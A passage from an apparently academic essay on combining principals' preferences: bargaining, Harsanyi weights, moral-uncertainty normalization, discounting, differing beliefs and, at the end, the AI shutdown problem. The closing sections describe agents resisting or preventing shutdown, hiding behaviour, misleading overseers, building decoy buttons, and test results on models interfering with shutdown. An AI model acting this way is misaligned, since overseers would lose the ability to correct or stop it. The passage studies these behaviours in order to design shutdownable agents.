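| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 61.80 | 61.80 |
| Relative utilitarianism | 75 | 75 |
| Largest sum | 99.75 | 75 |
| Equal gains in utility | 9.51 | 61.80 |

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a fundamental division in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules use utilities only to represent each person's choices, while the sum and equal-gains rules are based on the assumption that utilities measure something real.

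In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms on 30 pairs of students. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Another ten divided a dollar under a rule that one player could get at most 60 cents. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give that player 37.5 cents, but all ten pairs still split equally, as contraction consistency predicts. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to one player and one cent to the other. Scale invariance predicts 30 chips each, but every pair gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so each earned 40 cents.

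Nydegger and Owen concluded that people compare utilities between people when they can. Their results are strong evidence against scale invariance as a description of such bargains. The support for contraction consistency is weaker, because the rule "split the money equally" explains the behaviour of all 30 pairs.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 Harsanyi showed that a group's utility has to be a weighted sum if two conditions hold. Each person and the group must maximize expected utility, using the same probabilities, and the group must satisfy Pareto indifference. Then

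U = c + w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ

for some constant c and weights w₁, …, wₙ. The strong Pareto condition ensures that the weights can all be positive.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired. In outline, each lottery gives a list of the individuals' expected utilities, and by Pareto indifference the group's expected utility can depend only on that list. Mixing two lotteries in any proportion averages their lists in that proportion, and does the same to the group's expected utilities. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision maker violates the Pareto condition only slightly, her utility is still close to a weighted sum.

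The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone fixes the units. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem. When A and B divide 100 dollars and have weights 1 and w, the best division gives B w²/4 dollars, for any w up to 20. Every division in which B gets something is therefore best for some choice of weights.

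Another of Harsanyi's arguments leads to equal weights. An impartial person should choose as if she had the same chance of being anyone in society, and maximizing her expected utility then means maximizing the average. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this holds "without any additional ethical postulates". But she has to compare being Ann in one situation with being Bob in another, so the argument assumes the comparisons that the theorem lacks.

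In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. This would provide a common unit, but it would give more weight to people who notice finer differences.

A deeper dispute is whether the sum measures anything that matters, such as total welfare. Suppose B is indifferent between 25 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, as her square-root utility implies. Each extra dollar may do her less good than the one before, or every dollar may do her the same good and she may dislike risk. Her choices are the same either way, so the theorem puts the same square root into the sum, but in the second case the sum isn't total welfare. A planner who maximized expected total welfare in that case would prefer to give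 B the gamble, since it is worth 50 dollars on average, and would violate Pareto indifference.

Sen therefore objected that Harsanyi had shown only how to write the group's preferences as a formula, not that the group should maximize welfare. In 1991 the economist John Weymark examined the debate and largely agreed with Sen. Harsanyi's answer was that the risks people will take for something show how important it is to them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, still find his arguments for adding up utilities compelling.

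Sen and Weymark seem right about the theorem, since connecting utility with welfare requires a further premise. That premise matters less for an AI agent whose job is to satisfy its principals' preferences rather than to judge what is good for them. Unless it accepts Diamond's coin-toss objection to maximizing expected utility for a group, such an agent can use a weighted sum of their utilities without settling the dispute, though it still needs the weights.

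### An agent unsure which moral theory is right

The same problem arises when one agent divides its confidence between several moral theories. A natural rule is to multiply the strength of each theory's reasons for an option, its *choice-worthiness*, by the agent's credence in the theory and add up the results. This requires a common scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of average and total utilitarianism, which rank populations by average and by total wellbeing. If we choose units so that both theories assign the same values to worlds with one person, total utilitarianism determines the result for nearly every question about real populations, because its stakes are billions of times larger. Average utilitarianism determines nearly every result if we instead match the values for worlds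 with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

*Range normalization* gives every theory the same distance between the values of its best and worst options. *Variance normalization* gives every theory the same variance, the average squared distance of its options' values from their mean. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one theory gives half of 100 options a value of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives one option 1, one option 0 and the other 98 options 0.5. Both theories have a range of 1, so range normalization gives them the same scale. Variance normalization makes the second theory's range about seven times the first's.

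MacAskill and colleagues object to range normalization with the case of Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent in a theory that forbids all lies. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first, so it requires Sophie to tell the truth, and would do so even if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001 per cent.

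They argue that variance normalization gives theories with equal credence an equal say, and offer two ways of making this precise.

A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With n options, we can treat each theory as a point in n-dimensional space. The straight-line distance is then proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, the square root of their variance. Measuring distance by the largest difference on any one option supports range normalization instead. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the straight-line measure isn't obviously correct.

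Their other argument is based on how much a tiny increase in the agent's credence in a theory improves the agent's choices by that theory's own standards. Under suitable assumptions of ignorance, the chance that the increase reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the difference in the values the theory assigns them. The gain from reversing the choice equals that difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, and its average over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the theory's values.

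This is a better argument, because it doesn't depend on a choice of geometry. However, it's unclear why theories should have equal influence, since a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. The stronger motive is to prevent a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes from determining every decision.

Both methods make the choice depend on which options count. Suppose an agent has 54 per cent credence in theory P and 46 per cent in theory Q:

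| Option | Value on P | Value on Q |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | ½ |

Variance normalization selects a, by 1.15 to 1.13. Adding an exact copy of c changes the scores to 1.25 for a and 1.30 for b, so b wins. Range normalization selects a with or without the copy, because copying an option never changes the extremes. But if we instead add an option worth −1 on P and 0 on Q, P's range doubles, which halves P's influence. Then b wins, although the new option is worse than b on both theories.

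Normalizing separately for each decision can even produce a cycle. With only two options, every such method favors the option with more total credence behind it, which amounts to a majority vote among theories. If three equally credible theories rank the options like the voters in the Condorcet cycle, the agent's pairwise choices therefore form the same cycle.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to fix the scale once, over all the options the agent might face, weighting each option by the probability, before any evidence, that the agent would face it. This removes the cycles and allows a decision to have higher stakes on one theory than on another. But hardly anyone could calculate this scale. For an AI agent, the developer would have to choose the list of possible options, and that choice would affect how much each moral theory counted.

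Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their search for a clearly best method failed in a certain sense. He also notes that no method that satisfies the Pareto condition without a dictator can be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. Dependence on the options is therefore a drawback of the whole approach, whichever statistic is used.

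### Combining reward models

Developers who train a chatbot on several reward models need a common scale for the rewards. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to combining objectives and points out that the theorem's weights must be the same in every situation. A developer who wants harmlessness to count for more in medical conversations would therefore have to build this into the harmlessness reward itself.

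The unit of reward in the Bradley–Terry model measures how much annotators agree, not how important the difference is. Suppose 95 per cent of annotators agree about which of two answers is more polite, and 60 per cent agree about which is more accurate. The fitted reward gaps are about 2.94 for politeness and 0.41 for accuracy. Adding the two rewards would make politeness count about seven times as much as accuracy in this comparison, merely because people find politeness easier to judge.

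Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over a sample of answers would correct this, but the result would depend on the sample. If nearly all the sampled answers were equally accurate, the division would magnify trivial differences in accuracy. Asking annotators to choose between a more accurate answer and a more polite one would be better, because their choices would show how much of one quality they would give up for the other. The separate reward models lack this information.

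## One agent serving principals with different beliefs and discount rates

An agent can't simply add up its principals' rewards when they discount the future at different rates, even if they agree on a common scale and on weights. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that has two objectives, work and play, and does one or the other each day. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

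| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice with the same values, so it will play again. An agent that decides afresh each day therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table. The inconsistency comes from adding the two objectives, since each has a constant discount factor and would be time consistent by itself.

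### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis proves that no other way of combining the objectives avoids the problem while satisfying these axioms:

- **Expected utility.** The principals and the agent all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Everyone ranks plans for tomorrow in the same way today and tomorrow.
- **Pareto indifference.** If every principal is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
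- **Unrestricted domain and sensitivity.** The method works for any combination of principals' preferences, and each principal's preferences can affect the result.

The set-up also assumes that the value of a plan depends only on the agent's current situation, not on how the agent got there.

If there are two principals, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the agent's value for a plan is a constant plus w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the principals' values and the weights are the same in every situation. Dynamic consistency and expected utility together imply that principal i's value today is a reward for today's action plus a discount factor γᵢ times her value tomorrow. The agent's value has the same form, with its own discount factor γ.

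Suppose two plans begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the plans' values for the two principals, as they will judge them tomorrow. The agent can calculate its own difference today in two ways, which must give the same result. Discounting each principal's difference and then adding gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂, while adding first and then discounting gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). If only the second principal cares which plan the agent follows, D₁ is 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If only the first principal cares, γ must equal γ₁, so no single γ works in both cases when the principals' discount factors differ.

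### A reward that depends on history

Pitis keeps all the listed axioms and drops the assumption that history doesn't matter. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. To do this, it only has to remember one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

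The axioms determine only the ratio between the weights, so they leave the agent's own discount factor open. A more serious problem is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. After ten days, the weight on work relative to play is 357 times what it was at the start. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against requiring dynamic consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change and a later generation shouldn't have to carry out the wishes of an earlier one.

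As a compromise, he proposes *historical discounting*, under which the weights move part of the way back towards current preferences at each step. In one example, the preference for daily play gradually gives way to a preference for playing every tenth day. An agent that puts 90 per cent of the weight on its past priorities at each step plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, a loss of about 3 per cent. An agent that ignores its past priorities plays for the first five days and scores 2.635. A small departure from dynamic consistency therefore lets later preferences count with little loss by the first day's standards. However, the agent will sometimes abandon a plan, which exposes it to money pumps.

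### Groups that share a stream of benefits

Economists have studied the same conflict in households, firms and governments. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The couple chooses the option with the highest total discounted utility. Ten units of utility each today are worth 20 in total, and 15 each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

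The couple looks present-biased although neither partner is. Patience's discounted utility shrinks more slowly, so her preferences dominate comparisons between distant dates. In a large population whose discount factors range evenly from 0 to 1, total utility gives period t a weight of 1/(1 + t), a standard formula for present bias.

Jackson and Yariv show that methods other than total utility also have this problem. If a smooth utility function for the group respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent, its discount factor must equal some member's. That member is a dictator unless members with the same discount factor have different utility functions. The result depends on how time consistency is defined. The table below shows why a compromise fails. It gives the values of three streams of utility, each lasting three years, at three discount factors.

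| Utility in each year | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor ½ | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose a group has two members, with discount factors of 0 and 1, and uses the average, ½. Both members prefer yearly payoffs of 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10, because the first member counts only the first year and the second counts the total. But the group prefers 10, 10, 10, because a discount factor of ½ gives the loss in the middle year more weight, relative to the gains in the other two years, than either member does. Jackson and Yariv construct similar streams for less extreme discount factors.

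Majority voting doesn't help either. If a third member has a discount factor of ½, two of the three prefer the second stream to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, so they differ from those of the member with the median discount factor.

### Letting the weights change with the date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that the conflict depends on how time consistency is defined. Jackson and Yariv give the group a single utility function that doesn't change with the date, so what they call time consistency combines stationarity and time invariance. A group without a dictator can't be stationary if its members have different discount factors, but it can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

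They prove that a group that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities is time consistent if and only if member i's weight on date t is

wᵢβᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼβⱼᵗ,

where wᵢ is her starting weight and βᵢ her discount factor. It is time invariant if and only if the weights stay constant. The formula is Pitis's rule again. When discount factors are constant, the only part of the agent's history that matters is how long it has been running, so a reward that depends on history is just a reward that depends on the date. In the couple's case, the weights become proportional to 0.5 and 0.8 after one day. Waiting then wins by 13.35 to 13, as they planned.

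Millner and Heal point out that the shrinking weights give the same ranking as constant weights on each person's utility over the whole period, including the part already past. Constantine gets more of what he wants early on and less later, so his loss of influence over time may not be as unfair as it seems.

They illustrate this with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with constant weights treats the twins as having equal claims and gives Ada some of Bertha's savings. A time-consistent planner leaves the savings alone, and most people would probably agree that Bertha should keep them.

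The case is different when the people change. If a country finds a large oil deposit, each generation will decide how much to extract by weighing the opinions of the people alive at the time. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, but they don't claim it makes them right. An AI agent that serves the same couple for years is like the planner with the twins, so its weights should follow the formula. An agent that a city runs for several decades is more like the country with oil, and its first users shouldn't control it after they have gone.

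Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory participants to choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. But Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only once, so the experiment tested only stationarity. They also reinterpret Abi Adams and colleagues' 2014 study of household spending. The spending didn't fit constant weights and a shared discount factor, but much of it fitted weights that change over time in the way the formula requires.

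A group may arrive at these weights without aiming for consistency. In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, Alcalá (2018) studies people who pool their savings and share consumption in a Pareto-optimal way, and derives the same changing weights from their choices. The group's discount factor in each period is the weighted average of its members' factors. With equal starting weights, Constantine and Patience would have a joint factor of 0.65 at first and 0.68 a period later. It would approach 0.8 as Patience's weight approached 1. This average is one way to choose the discount factor that Pitis's axioms leave open.

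### Giving up expected utility instead

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) keeps stationarity and the Pareto condition but drops the requirement that the group maximize expected discounted utility. It considers a single reward that arrives at an uncertain time. Each member has a fixed date that she would find just as good as the uncertain one, and the group evaluates the uncertain time by a weighted average of these dates.

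Suppose a reward is equally likely to arrive now or in ten days. Constantine, whose daily discount factor is 0.5, values this gamble as much as a certain reward after 1.0 days. For Patience, whose factor is 0.8, the equivalent delay is 2.6 days. If the couple weights these delays equally, it treats the gamble as a certain delay of their average, 1.8 days. Mu and colleagues prove that every stationary preference that satisfies the Pareto condition uses a weighted average of this kind. Under such a preference, adding the same independent delay to every option never changes the group's choice.

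The price is lottery independence. The result also covers only single rewards, while most agents produce a stream of benefits.

| Approach | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis's agent that decides afresh each day | Expected utility, Pareto indifference, independence from history | Dynamic consistency |
| Pitis's changing weights | Expected utility, Pareto indifference, dynamic consistency | Independence from history |
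| Jackson and Yariv's couple | Unanimity, time invariance | Stationarity, time consistency |
| Millner and Heal's changing weights | Unanimity, time consistency | Stationarity, time invariance |
| Mu and colleagues' average dates | Pareto condition, stationarity | Expected discounted utility |

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Principals with different beliefs create a similar problem. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, supposes that each person maximizes expected utility using her own probabilities, and asks whether a group can do the same with one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the group must follow unanimous strict preferences, the only possible rules under some technical restrictions are dictatorships. Under the strong Pareto condition, no rule is possible. The restrictions exclude special cases, such as people who all have the same beliefs.

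The difficulty is easiest to see if some outcomes matter only to Alice and others only to Bob. Bob doesn't care about a bet that affects only Alice, so the strong Pareto condition requires the group to rank such bets as she does, using her probabilities. It has to use Bob's probabilities for bets that affect only him. A group with a single set of probabilities can't do both if Alice's and Bob's probabilities differ. This argument resembles Pitis's proof, with states in place of dates and probabilities in place of discount factors.

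Giving up expected utility doesn't help with different beliefs the way it did with different discount rates. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, examines a much wider class of preferences under uncertainty and finds that consistent aggregation is still impossible unless everyone maximizes expected utility and has the same beliefs.

### Shifting weight to the better predictor

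Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what an agent must do if its principals disagree about the facts but want a policy that no other policy could improve on for both. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

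Cutting the cake in half gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that gives their utilities constant weights won't follow it. Once the robot has seen the cake, the colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one.

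Critch and Russell prove that after observations o, a Pareto-optimal agent must maximize

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. Pᵢ(o) is the probability that principal i gave to those observations in advance, and Eᵢ is an expectation based on her beliefs.

If the agent can choose between policies at random, the possible pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, as in Nash's bargaining problem. Any Pareto-optimal pair therefore maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights. Each expectation Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is the sum of Pᵢ(o)Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] over possible observations o, where Pᵢ and Eᵢ use principal i's beliefs. The agent can choose its response to each observation separately, so to maximize the weighted sum it must maximize each observation's contribution.

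When the cake is red, the equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it equally and 3 for giving it all to Bob. A second such successful prediction by Alice would raise the ratio to 81 to 1, and ten in a row would raise it to about 3.5 billion to 1. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the ratio of the weights stays the same, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

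The agent avoids Mongin's impossibility by letting its utility function vary with the state. It treats "Alice gets the whole cake" as a better outcome when the cake is red, although nobody else does. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that the agent acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided which principal was right about both the world and what to value, and as if each observation were evidence about the toss. He accepts that this mixes facts and values in a way many people would consider a mistake.

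### A fair bargain or a bet they will regret

The best argument for shifting the weights is that both principals would agree to it. Critch considers countries that must decide whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. They are more likely to cooperate if each expects to do well under the shared system's policy. A policy with constant weights leaves out bets that both countries would like to make.

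But the bet over the cake leaves Alice and Bob with a total of 30 units instead of 40, whatever the colour. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each could have had for certain. They both expect to gain only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds.

Rewarding a good prediction in this way is also odd. Alice's success is a reason to trust her next forecast, but it doesn't make her interests more important than Bob's. Bob will also be unhappy when the cake turns out to be red. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the principals are still willing to honour it after the agent settles the bets.

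The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should take his opinion into account, and Critch suggests that she might accept a lower weight in return for his information. Critch also warns that principals may misreport their beliefs to get more from the agent. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee fairness. A policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto-optimal, but Bob would do better to refuse it and get his own robot.

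### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015) makes a more basic objection in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. He calls agreement *spurious* when people have the same preference for different reasons, and argues that such agreement gives a third party no reason to act. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

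Mongin argues, without assuming that anyone is irrational, that a preference alone isn't a reason for someone else to act. Even if everyone wants a bridge, a planner needs to know why, because they may have overlooked how it will affect trade. In the cake example, Alice accepts the bet because she thinks the cake will probably be red, and Bob accepts it because he thinks the cake will probably be green. The robot can't believe both, so it can't combine their reasons into a case for the bet.

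One reply is that the cake belongs to Alice and Bob, who are entitled to gamble with it. Mongin's own distinction between preferring something and deciding on it applies here. If they discuss the bet and tell the robot to settle it, the instruction from both principals is a good reason to obey, even if the bet is unwise. But if the robot only infers from their beliefs that they would like to bet, its only basis for acting is a spurious agreement.

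For cases without such an instruction, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a weaker Pareto condition in 2004. It applies only to choices that depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probabilities. The group can then maximize expected utility, using a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, the robot gives each colour a probability of ½ and cuts the cake in half.

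Such an agent still learns who predicts well. If the cake turns out to be red, updating the averaged beliefs by the usual rules of probability gives Alice's other forecasts nine times the weight of Bob's, while their interests still count equally. However, the agent will sometimes reject a policy that both principals prefer. That seems acceptable when the preference depends on a factual disagreement, especially if the agent knows more than they do. Pitis makes the related point that settling bets between principals leads to worse results when the agent has better information than they do, so it makes sense to try to bring their probabilities together first.

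An AI agent should therefore use one set of probabilities for all its principals by default, and shift its priorities only to settle bets that they have knowingly made. It should also limit how large those bets can become, because a country that has lost nearly all its influence over a shared AI system will probably stop honouring the agreement.

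## Consistency axioms and an agent's response to shutdown

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals well. He proves that an agent satisfying a few ordinary consistency axioms will often interfere with the button. A designer may therefore have good reason to want an agent that violates one of them.

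### How the axioms lead to interference

Suppose a research agent will discover 2 facts in total if someone presses its shutdown button now and 5 if nobody does. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50% | 3.5 |
| Prevent | 10% | 4.7 |
| Cause | 90% | 2.3 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts tries to prevent the press. Thornley reaches the same conclusion without assuming expected utility, from these premises:

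- **Menu independence.** The preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. This is closely related to contraction consistency.
- **Transitivity.** This is the same as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- **Better chances.** An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- **Weakened independence.** Moving probability between outcomes that the agent ranks equally makes no difference.
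- **Backward induction.** The agent predicts its later choices and judges its present actions accordingly, like the sophisticated chooser.
- **Indifference to the attempt.** The agent may care whether someone presses the button, but not whether it tried to interfere.

By backward induction, each action amounts to a lottery between "pressed" and "not pressed". Given indifference to the attempt and weakened independence, each result is equally good whichever action led to it, so the actions differ only in how likely they make each result. If the agent prefers "not pressed", the better chances axiom implies that it ranks preventing the press above leaving the button alone, and leaving it alone above causing the press. If it prefers "pressed", the order is reversed. Transitivity connects these comparisons, and menu independence means they still hold when all three actions are available.

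An agent with no preference between the two results would have no such reason to interfere. But Thornley shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose the agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts before an early or a late shutdown, and prefers more facts to fewer when the timing is the same. With complete preferences, it can lack a preference between two results only if it is exactly indifferent, and adding one fact to either result breaks the indifference. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of an early and a late result.

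Interfering with shutdown normally uses time and computing power, but a patient agent will accept that loss. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and an extra day with no discoveries makes no difference to it. It will give up 50 facts today to avoid being shut down before it can discover 101 tomorrow. Discounting the future more heavily would reduce how much the agent is willing to give up, but would also make it worse at long tasks.

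Indifference to the attempt looks like the easiest premise to reject, since developers could train an agent to dislike interfering, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead its overseers or build a decoy button, and a large enough gain might outweigh its dislike. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed correcting the agent's utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to the button. This violates menu independence, and Nate Soares and colleagues found that such agents could still fail to be shutdownable.

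### Dropping completeness

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness instead. A *trajectory* is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. An agent that satisfies *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST, has preferences among trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference behaviourally, so an agent lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music might prefer law if the salary were high enough, but no improvement to a trajectory makes a POST agent prefer it to one of a different length.

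An agent that also chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain when it will shut down, so each of its options leaves some chance of shutdown at every possible time. He assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer with no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

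This leads to *neutrality*. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent chooses it, however the options affect the chance of each length. Thornley's example is an agent that has wrongly learned to care only about making paperclips:

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if it is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
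|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip at either length. The proposal's main attraction is that it works here even though the agent has the wrong goal.

Neutrality alone leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn 1 dollar now, or wait and earn 3 dollars later if it is still running. Waiting is better only if shutdown comes late. Thornley therefore extends the rule so that the agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. The sum requires a common utility scale across lengths, just as adding up different people's utilities requires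 a common scale across people. Developers can set this scale by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries.

The rule has exceptions. A paperclip agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button by accident. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and survives. With equal scales, resisting then scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. His reply is good if effective resistance takes a lot of resources, but a very capable agent may find a method that takes few.

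### Experiments with trained agents

Ordinary training tends to remove gaps in preferences, because an agent that can fully observe its situation always has a best policy that involves no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward designed to prevent this. The agent collects coins in the same small maze many times, without remembering its earlier runs. On run i, a coin of value c earns

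λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the best reward on the second run is 0.95 for repeating the first run's length and 1.05 for switching. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick each length half the time and collect as much as it can.

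In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether this behaviour carries over to new mazes. They trained agents on 976 mazes, each with a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on 200 others. They scored "neutrality" by how randomly the agents chose between a shorter and a longer run, with 1 for an even split, and "usefulness" by the share of available coins the agents collected in a run of the chosen length. They used two standard learning algorithms. The new reward raised neutrality from 0 to 0.75 with one algorithm and 0.77 with the other. It also raised usefulness, from 0.67 and 0.64 to 0.74 with both, perhaps because randomness discouraged the agents from memorizing the training mazes.

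A later write-up, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, extends the method to two language models. Training used 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. On unfamiliar tasks, both trained models split their choices almost evenly between the best short option and the best long one. A harder test used 500 gambles, which training had not included. As in the paperclip example, interfering with shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length.

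| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after | Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

The effect is large, but an agent that interferes with its off switch a quarter of the time isn't safe. It's also unclear whether Llama learned neutrality. When interfering gave a better score at every length, a neutral agent should have interfered. The trained Qwen model tended to do so, but Llama still tended not to, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown instead. Both models are small, and they chose from written options rather than acting as agents.

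### Whether capable agents would fill the gaps

Incomplete preferences can make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent has a long trajectory with 5 facts. Someone offers to exchange it for a short trajectory with 5 facts, and then to exchange the short one for a long trajectory with 4 facts. The agent has no preference in either exchange, so if it tosses a coin each time, it has a one in four chance of ending up with something worse than it started with. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2019 gave versions of the argument that capable agents would complete their preferences to avoid such losses. Selection could also lead to complete preferences, without any decision by the agent, if developers keep the agents that waste least.

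Thornley replies that the agent can be a resolute chooser. If it refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down, it can accept the first exchange but not the second. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options matter in this way, but a designer only needs to be able to build such an agent. Sami Petersen has worked on choice rules that protect agents with incomplete preferences from exploitation, and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes this work as a complement to Thornley's approach.

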